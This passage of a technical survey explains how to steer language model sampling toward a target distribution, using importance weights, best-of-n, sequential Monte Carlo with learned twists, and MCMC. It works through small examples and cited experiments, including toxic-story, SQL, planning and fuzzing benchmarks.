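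The results were more mixed when the same model wrote test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. Both methods used an exact check at the end. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the token rule, a gap of about two standard errors. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same (37.4% and 37.0%). The token rule came slightly closer to the target's mix of data types, but the difference was within the margin of error.

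On this task, VGB's advantage in accuracy also depended on the value network's input. VGB had an advantage when the input was the average of the model's hidden states over all the generated tokens, but not when it was only the state at the latest token. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the latest state mainly reflects recent tokens.

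## Correcting the token rule with many weighted samples

Backtracking corrects a token rule by erasing tokens from a single text. Another approach keeps the rule unchanged, draws many texts from it, and weights each one to correct for the rule's errors. With enough samples, the weighted texts follow the target distribution. The number needed can be very large, so sequential Monte Carlo weights partial texts during generation, dropping those with low weights early and copying those with high weights.

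### Importance weights

Let q be the steered distribution of any token rule. The importance weight of a text y is

w(y) = p(y) φ(y) / q(y).

A text that the rule produces too often gets a low weight. The program draws K texts from q and returns one of them with probability proportional to its weight. This doesn't require the normaliser Z, because dividing every weight by Z wouldn't change their proportions. But q must give positive probability to every text that the target allows, because the program can't return a text that it never draws.

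For a mask, w(y) is the product of the normalisers N(x) along the text, which are the factors that distort masked texts. In the two-token example, masking produces aa 60% of the time and ba 40%. Their weights are 0.06/0.6 = 0.1 and 0.20/0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.06 and 0.20, which rescale to the target probabilities of 23.1% and 76.9%.

Those percentages hold only for large K. With one sample, the weight has no effect and the program returns aa 60% of the time. That share falls to 44% with two samples and 26% with ten.

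*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) cites a result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL(σ ‖ q). This divergence is only 0.28 nats in the example, but it can be far larger for long texts. In those cases, a token rule that starts closer to the target needs far fewer samples.

A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w². Six copies of aa and four of ba have an effective sample size of 6.4. If one text has nearly all the weight, the effective size is close to one, however many texts the program drew.

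### Best-of-n as a distribution

Best-of-n sampling also draws several texts and returns one, but it always picks the one with the highest reward. It turns the base model's distribution and a reward into a new distribution over finished texts, which we can write down and compare with the exponential target.

Dai and Du's formula for this distribution, which weights each text by F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, assumes that no two texts have the same reward. F(y) is the share of base-model texts whose reward is at most that of y. To allow for ties, let F⁻(y) be the share whose reward is strictly lower. All n draws have rewards no higher than y's with probability F(y)ⁿ, and strictly lower ones with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If the program breaks ties at random, then

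q(y) = p(y) × ( F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ ) / ( F(y) − F⁻(y) ).

When no reward level has much probability, the fraction is close to n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. This explains the bound on the KL cost that Mudgal and colleagues used. The average of log F(y) over the selected texts is −1/n, so

KL(q ‖ p) = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

When samples tie in reward, the KL divergence from the base model is lower than the formula gives. In the two-token example with a reward of 1 for ending in a, best-of-4 succeeds 70% of the time with a divergence of 0.42 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The exponential target with β = 0.53 is the same distribution. For any yes-or-no reward, some β gives this match, because both methods change only how probability is divided between the texts that succeed and those that fail.

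With more reward levels, best-of-n and the exponential target differ. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.8 and a KL divergence of 0.636 nats from the base model. The exponential target with the same average reward has a divergence of 0.617 nats, the lowest possible for that average.

The difference is much larger when a few rewards are extreme. Best-of-n can make a text at most n times as probable as it was under the base model. Suppose a faulty reward model gives one text in a thousand a score of 100. Best-of-4 returns such a text at most 0.4% of the time, whereas the exponential target just described would almost always return one. If the high scores are correct, this limit is a drawback, because best-of-4 rarely returns the best texts.

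In importance weighting, increasing the number of draws K brings the output distribution closer to a fixed target, whereas in best-of-n, increasing the number of draws n moves the output distribution towards the highest rewards. In best-of-n, n therefore sets both the computing budget and the guidance strength.

### Extending, weighting and resampling

Both methods finish every text before judging it, even if it went wrong at the start. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) judges texts as they grow. It keeps K partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

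1. Extend each particle x by a token v drawn from the token rule q.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by p(v | x)/q(v | x) × ψ(xv)/ψ(x). At the last token, the text weight φ(y) replaces ψ(xv).
3. Draw K particles from the current set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, and make all the weights equal again.

The twist function ψ estimates how promising a prefix is, and the ideal twist is the prefix value V. At each length, the particles approximate an intermediate target proportional to p(x)ψ(x). When the weights are multiplied over a whole text, each intermediate ψ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave the ordinary importance weight. A poor twist therefore doesn't change the distribution that SMC approaches as K grows, as long as it never assigns zero to a prefix that can still succeed. However, the twist does determine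 which partial texts survive, and therefore how many particles SMC needs.

In the two-token example with a mask as the token rule, suppose six of ten particles begin with a and four with b. If ψ is 1 everywhere, all ten have equal weight after the first token, and their weights differ only after the second. If ψ equals V, each particle that begins with a has weight 0.1 after the first token, and each that begins with b has weight 0.5. Resampling then leaves an average of 2.3 particles that begin with a and 7.7 that begin with b, and the second step doesn't change their weights.

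In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used SMC to enforce constraints on language models. In one example, the model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With masking alone, it wrote "mortg" and "infl", which are within the limit but have no good completion within it. Lew and colleagues keep the mask and weight each particle by N(x). After "mortg", the model gives the allowed tokens little probability, so the particle's weight drops and resampling tends to remove it, which they describe as a form of hindsight.

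The program could also draw tokens from the unmasked model and give zero weight to any particle that breaks the rule. The target is the same, but the weights vary more, so the program needs more particles. With ten unmasked samples in the two-token example, there is a 5% chance that none ends in "a".

Lew and colleagues say that SMC takes about as much computation as beam search, but the two serve different purposes. Beam search looks for the single most probable text, which tends to be short. For the same prompt, the one-word completion "no" has a probability of about eight in a million under LLaMA-7B, yet it is more probable than any particular long completion. SMC draws samples, so long completions appear in proportion to their combined probability.

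Their implementation also saves computation by storing the model's results for prefixes that several particles share. To avoid filling the set with copies, it extends each particle in several ways and then chooses among the extensions without replacement.

### Learned twists

A mask's normaliser covers only the next token. For goals that depend on the finished text, Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate ψ. Their contrastive method raises ψ on prefixes of texts from the target and lowers it on prefixes drawn in proportion to p(x)ψ(x). At each length, this reduces the KL divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes to the twisted one. They chose this direction because it heavily penalises giving a low value to a prefix that is likely under the target. SMC would tend to discard such a prefix even when it would have led to a good text.

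The learned twist can also guide the choice of tokens, with q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x)ψ(xv). Before the last token, the weight for each step is then

Σ p(v | x) ψ(xv) / ψ(x),

which is one whenever ψ satisfies the recursion for prefix values. The weights thus measure how far the estimates are from being consistent with one another, and resampling corrects the inconsistency.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter story model, trying to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Importance weighting of texts from the base model generally found none. When SMC drew tokens from the base model and used learned twists for resampling, it came close to the target but needed many particles. Using the twists to choose the tokens reduced the number of particles needed by orders of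 magnitude, and resampling then made no noticeable difference.

### Measuring the distance to the target

The same weights can be used to measure how close a method is to its target. Multiplying together the average weights from each step gives an estimate Ẑ whose expected value is exactly Z. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log Ẑ over many runs is at most log Z.

To get an upper bound on log Z, Zhao and colleagues start with an exact sample from the target and keep it through every resampling step, while running the other K − 1 particles as usual. The average of log Ẑ over such runs is at least log Z. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is at least the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, between SMC's output distribution and the target.

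For masking in the two-token example, log Z is −1.35:

| Samples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.66 | −1.06 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −1.52 | −1.20 | 0.32 |

With one sample, the gap equals the sum of the two divergences between masking and the target. With two samples, the actual sum is 0.20 nats, below the limit of 0.32 nats.

We usually lack exact samples from the target, but we can get them for some tasks. In infilling, the model must write text that leads to a given ending. If the base model writes a whole story and we take its last words as the required ending, the rest of the story is an exact sample from the target for that ending.

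Once log Z is known, we can also evaluate any method that reports the probability of its own texts, since

KL(q ‖ σ) = average over q of log( q(y) / (p(y)φ(y)) ) + log Z.

Zhao and colleagues compared single samples from token rules with learned twists and from two kinds of fine-tuned model. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that minimises KL(q ‖ σ), while DPG minimises KL(σ ‖ q). Each cell gives KL(q ‖ σ) and then KL(σ ‖ q), in nats:

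| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews with a given sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.9, 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest divergence in the direction that it minimises but not in the other, which suggests that it undersamples some of the texts in the target. The contrastive twists do well on the first two tasks. On infilling, correcting even DPG's divergence of 4.9 nats by importance weighting would take on the order of exp(4.9), or about 130, samples.

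Golowich and colleagues caution that estimates of Z are guaranteed to give tight bounds only if SMC is already accurate. If no particle has reached the texts that contribute most to Z, a lower bound alone can stay far below log Z with no sign of the gap.

### Adding tests that are too slow for a mask

Computing a mask means checking every token in the vocabulary at every step, which rules out slow checks such as running a program. Loula and colleagues use the grammar as a mask and apply slower checks only to the tokens drawn. Each step multiplies a particle's weight by the mask's normaliser N(x) and by the ratio of the slow check's score after the new token to its score before.

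They tested the system on four tasks, each with its own slow check. In the first, the model translated a description of a block-stacking goal into a formal planning language, and the check simulated a plan known to be correct. For data-science problems in Python, the check ran the unfinished code on a test case to see whether it raised errors. For SQL queries, it confirmed that each column belonged to the table in use. For molecules, it tested whether a partial string could still describe a valid one.

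These are the average scores with ten particles. The molecule score measures how closely a molecule resembles a drug, and the other scores are the fraction of answers that were correct. The Python task used no grammar.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and importance weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
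| Mask and slow check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, weights and slow check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All of these, with resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The slow checks account for much of the gain on the first three tasks. Correcting the mask's distortion helps clearly on SQL but adds little elsewhere once the slow checks are in use. Resampling helps on every task except SQL. On three of the four tasks, SMC did at least as well as importance weighting did with ten times as many particles. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

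Some of these checks use information that an ordinary user wouldn't have, such as a correct plan. Their contribution therefore shows how much a good signal helps, separately from the benefit of better sampling.

Loula and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that closeness to the target explains the improvement. First, they estimated log Z − KL(q ‖ σ) for the methods that use the slow checks. Log Z is the same for every method on a given problem, so a higher estimate means a smaller divergence from the target. Methods without importance weights were further from the target on all four tasks. Adding weights reduced the divergence most on SQL, where it also raised accuracy most.

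Second, they measured the correlation between each answer's total weight and its score. On planning goals, it was 0.14 with the grammar and weights alone, 0.68 with the slow check added, and 0.79 with resampling added too. On SQL, where the methods differed less in accuracy, all the correlations were about 0.8.

The explanation doesn't fit the molecule task, where resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 but didn't significantly reduce the divergence. The divergence estimates come from one representative problem per task. Adding a check also changes the target, so a higher correlation afterward may reflect a better target rather than a better approximation.

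### Revising a finished text

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) corrects a sample by proposing a series of changes to it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* applies this idea to grammars. The program starts with a masked text y, keeps a random part of its beginning, and uses the mask to write a new ending. If r(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing the new text y′ from y, the program accepts y′ with probability

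min( 1, p(y′) r(y | y′) / ( p(y) r(y′ | y) ) ),

and otherwise keeps y. Z cancels from the ratio. Every proposal is valid, so stopping early costs accuracy in the distribution but never breaks the grammar.

The simplest version rewrites the whole text at each step. In the two-token example, it always accepts a change from aa to ba and accepts the reverse with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The chance of holding aa starts at 60% and falls to 41% after one step, 32% after two and 27% after three, approaching the target's 23.1%. Other versions rewrite from a point chosen uniformly at random, or favour points where the model was uncertain. If there is always some chance of rewriting the whole text, the total variation distance from the target shrinks steadily towards zero.

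The main application is fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote test files for the database SQLite, only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts followed the grammar, so rejection sampling would be slow. The MCMC samples were closer to the target distribution than those from masking or ASAp, and fuzzers that started from them reached more of the code of the program being tested.

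An MCMC chain has to make its changes one after another, while SMC can extend all its particles at the same time. But a chain can still replace an early token based on the finished text, whereas SMC can't recover a beginning after dropping every particle that starts with it.

### How particles collapse

Resampling removes texts permanently, so a misleading score can eliminate a good candidate. Suppose one of ten particles could lead to a good text, but a twist wrongly gives it a twentieth of the score of each of the others. It has about a 5% chance of surviving that round of resampling. If it is removed, later scores can only affect the selection among descendants of the other nine, even if those scores are accurate.

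Even with good scores, repeated resampling can leave all the particles with the same opening tokens. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, point out that this shared history reduces diversity. A common remedy is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of K.

Feedback early in a sentence also helps. To generate sentences with a given syntax tree, Xefteri and colleagues used a tagger that judges after each word how well the sentence fits the tree. This guidance raised a standard measure of agreement with the requested trees from 12 to 94 out of 100 for GPT2-large.

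If the token rule rarely makes progress, there may be nothing worth copying. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *LatticeBridge*, found that drawing tokens from the base model and then reweighting them quickly led to collapse. They therefore favoured tokens that brought a required phrase closer to completion. With a small recurrent network and 96 particles, they compared this method with best-of-16 on tasks that required up to three phrases from the input:

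| Task | Success, best-of-16 | Success, SMC | Seconds, best-of-16 | Seconds, SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from concepts | 0% | 75.8% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 39.1% | 47.3% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.83 |

On biographies, SMC still failed almost every time. On restaurant descriptions, its texts overlapped less with human-written references than best-of-16's texts did. The system also copies the most advanced particles at fixed intervals. Alpay and Kilictas describe this copying as a way to direct the search rather than as exact sampling.

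### Error bounds for imperfect scores

Golowich and colleagues work out how many particles are enough when the twist is an imperfect estimate of V. Their bound depends on two quantities. C is the largest factor by which the exact token rule raises any token's base probability. D limits the error in the estimates, as the largest χ² divergence at any length between the target's distribution over prefixes and the one that the estimates imply. (The χ² divergence averages squared relative differences between two distributions.) If SMC draws tokens from the base model for H steps, its total variation distance from the target is at most

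H √( C (D + 1) / K ).

This guarantee needs the estimates to be accurate only on average, while the guarantee for a token rule requires accuracy at every prefix. The particles can also run in parallel, so the time grows in proportion to H, whereas VGB needs at least on the order of H² sequential steps. But even with perfect estimates, the bound requires two million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1 when there are 100 steps and C = 2.

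Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC can need on the order of √H particles even with perfect estimates, although the exact token rule needs only one sample. This happens because resampling makes each particle's survival depend on what the others happened to draw.

To fix this, they choose a particle at random, extend it with a token from the base model, and keep the result with probability V̂(xv)/(η V̂(x)), where η is at least as large as any ratio V̂(xv)/V̂(x). They repeat this until they have K new particles. The bound then becomes H √(D/K), which is zero when the estimates are perfect.

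If the estimates are within a fixed factor of the truth at every prefix, the program can also accept or reject whole SMC runs according to their estimate of Z. With enough particles, the error then falls exponentially as the computation grows.

Any method that chooses particles without looking ahead needs more of them as the length H grows. Even when every estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 20, the lower bound on the number of particles is slightly below log H. The known upper bounds grow at least in proportion to H, so the true requirement is somewhere between the two.

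To test the theory, Golowich and colleagues steered Qwen3-0.6B from one prompt towards the distribution it would have under another. This made the target easy to sample and the exact prefix values easy to compute. As the bound predicts, SMC's error with 32 particles rose with the divergence of the estimates, and separately with the distance between the base model and the target.

The results were different on mathematics problems. SMC with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in MATH500, with 100 runs of each method per problem. But when the researchers made the scores sharper or flatter on ten of the problems, accuracy was often higher when the divergence from the target was larger. They suspect that sharper scores are better at removing wrong partial solutions but also remove some correct ones.

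This contrasts with the evidence from Loula and colleagues. A user who needs one correct answer loses nothing if the sampler misses half the correct solutions, but the divergence penalizes this heavily. Closeness to the target matters more when the user needs varied outputs, as in fuzzing.

### Recent answers

Learning a twist is hardest when the base model almost never writes what the user wants, because the training samples then contain few successes. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied this problem with the same toxic-story model. They used the tenth power of the classifier's probability as the text weight, and rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of stories.

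This method fine-tunes the base model on SMC's own output, learns a new twist for the fine-tuned model, and repeats. It keeps the original target by multiplying each text's weight by the ratio of the text's probability under the original model to its probability under the new one. The divergence of the twisted token rule from the target fell from 7.97 to 7.03 nats in the first round and to 7.02 in the second. Later rounds still made the texts more toxic for a given number of particles. Because the method changes the model's parameters, only its sampling stage counts as steering in the sense used here.

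*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. Its particles grow in blocks of tokens, and their weights depend only on rewards for the text so far. After resampling, the program finds duplicates with low rewards and tries to rewrite their last blocks, using the MCMC acceptance rule. To judge a rewrite, it generates several short continuations of the old and new versions and compares their estimated prefix values. This lookahead takes a lot of compute, so the program uses it only where the particles have started to collapse.

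With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of MATH500. It did better than best-of-n, earlier SMC methods and a model trained with reinforcement learning. But the resampling and rewriting stages have slightly different target distributions, so the output doesn't follow either exactly. The results suggest that the method is good at finding correct answers, but they aren't evidence that it samples accurately.

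*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses SMC to make small models practise particular constructions with language learners, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A fast check gives more weight to unfinished sentences that contain a cue such as "enjoy". Once a sentence is complete, a parser checks for the whole construction. The fast check is a hand-written twist, so the method needs no training data.

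For five constructions, this raised the success rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 58% to as much as 98%. The best earlier result was 96.3%, from a 70-billion-parameter model with detailed prompts and an extra validation step. Another language model judged whether the constructions were present in the outputs, and human ratings of 99 outputs broadly agreed with it. McCurdy and colleagues always took the particle with the highest weight. This suits a tutor that needs one good sentence, but it doesn't give a sample from the target distribution.

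Writing such checks by hand for the hundreds of constructions in a full syllabus would be slow. McCurdy and colleagues therefore had a large model write the checking programs, test them on a small model, and revise them when the output lacked the construction. The large model is needed only once, and a teacher can read and correct the programs before the small model uses them.
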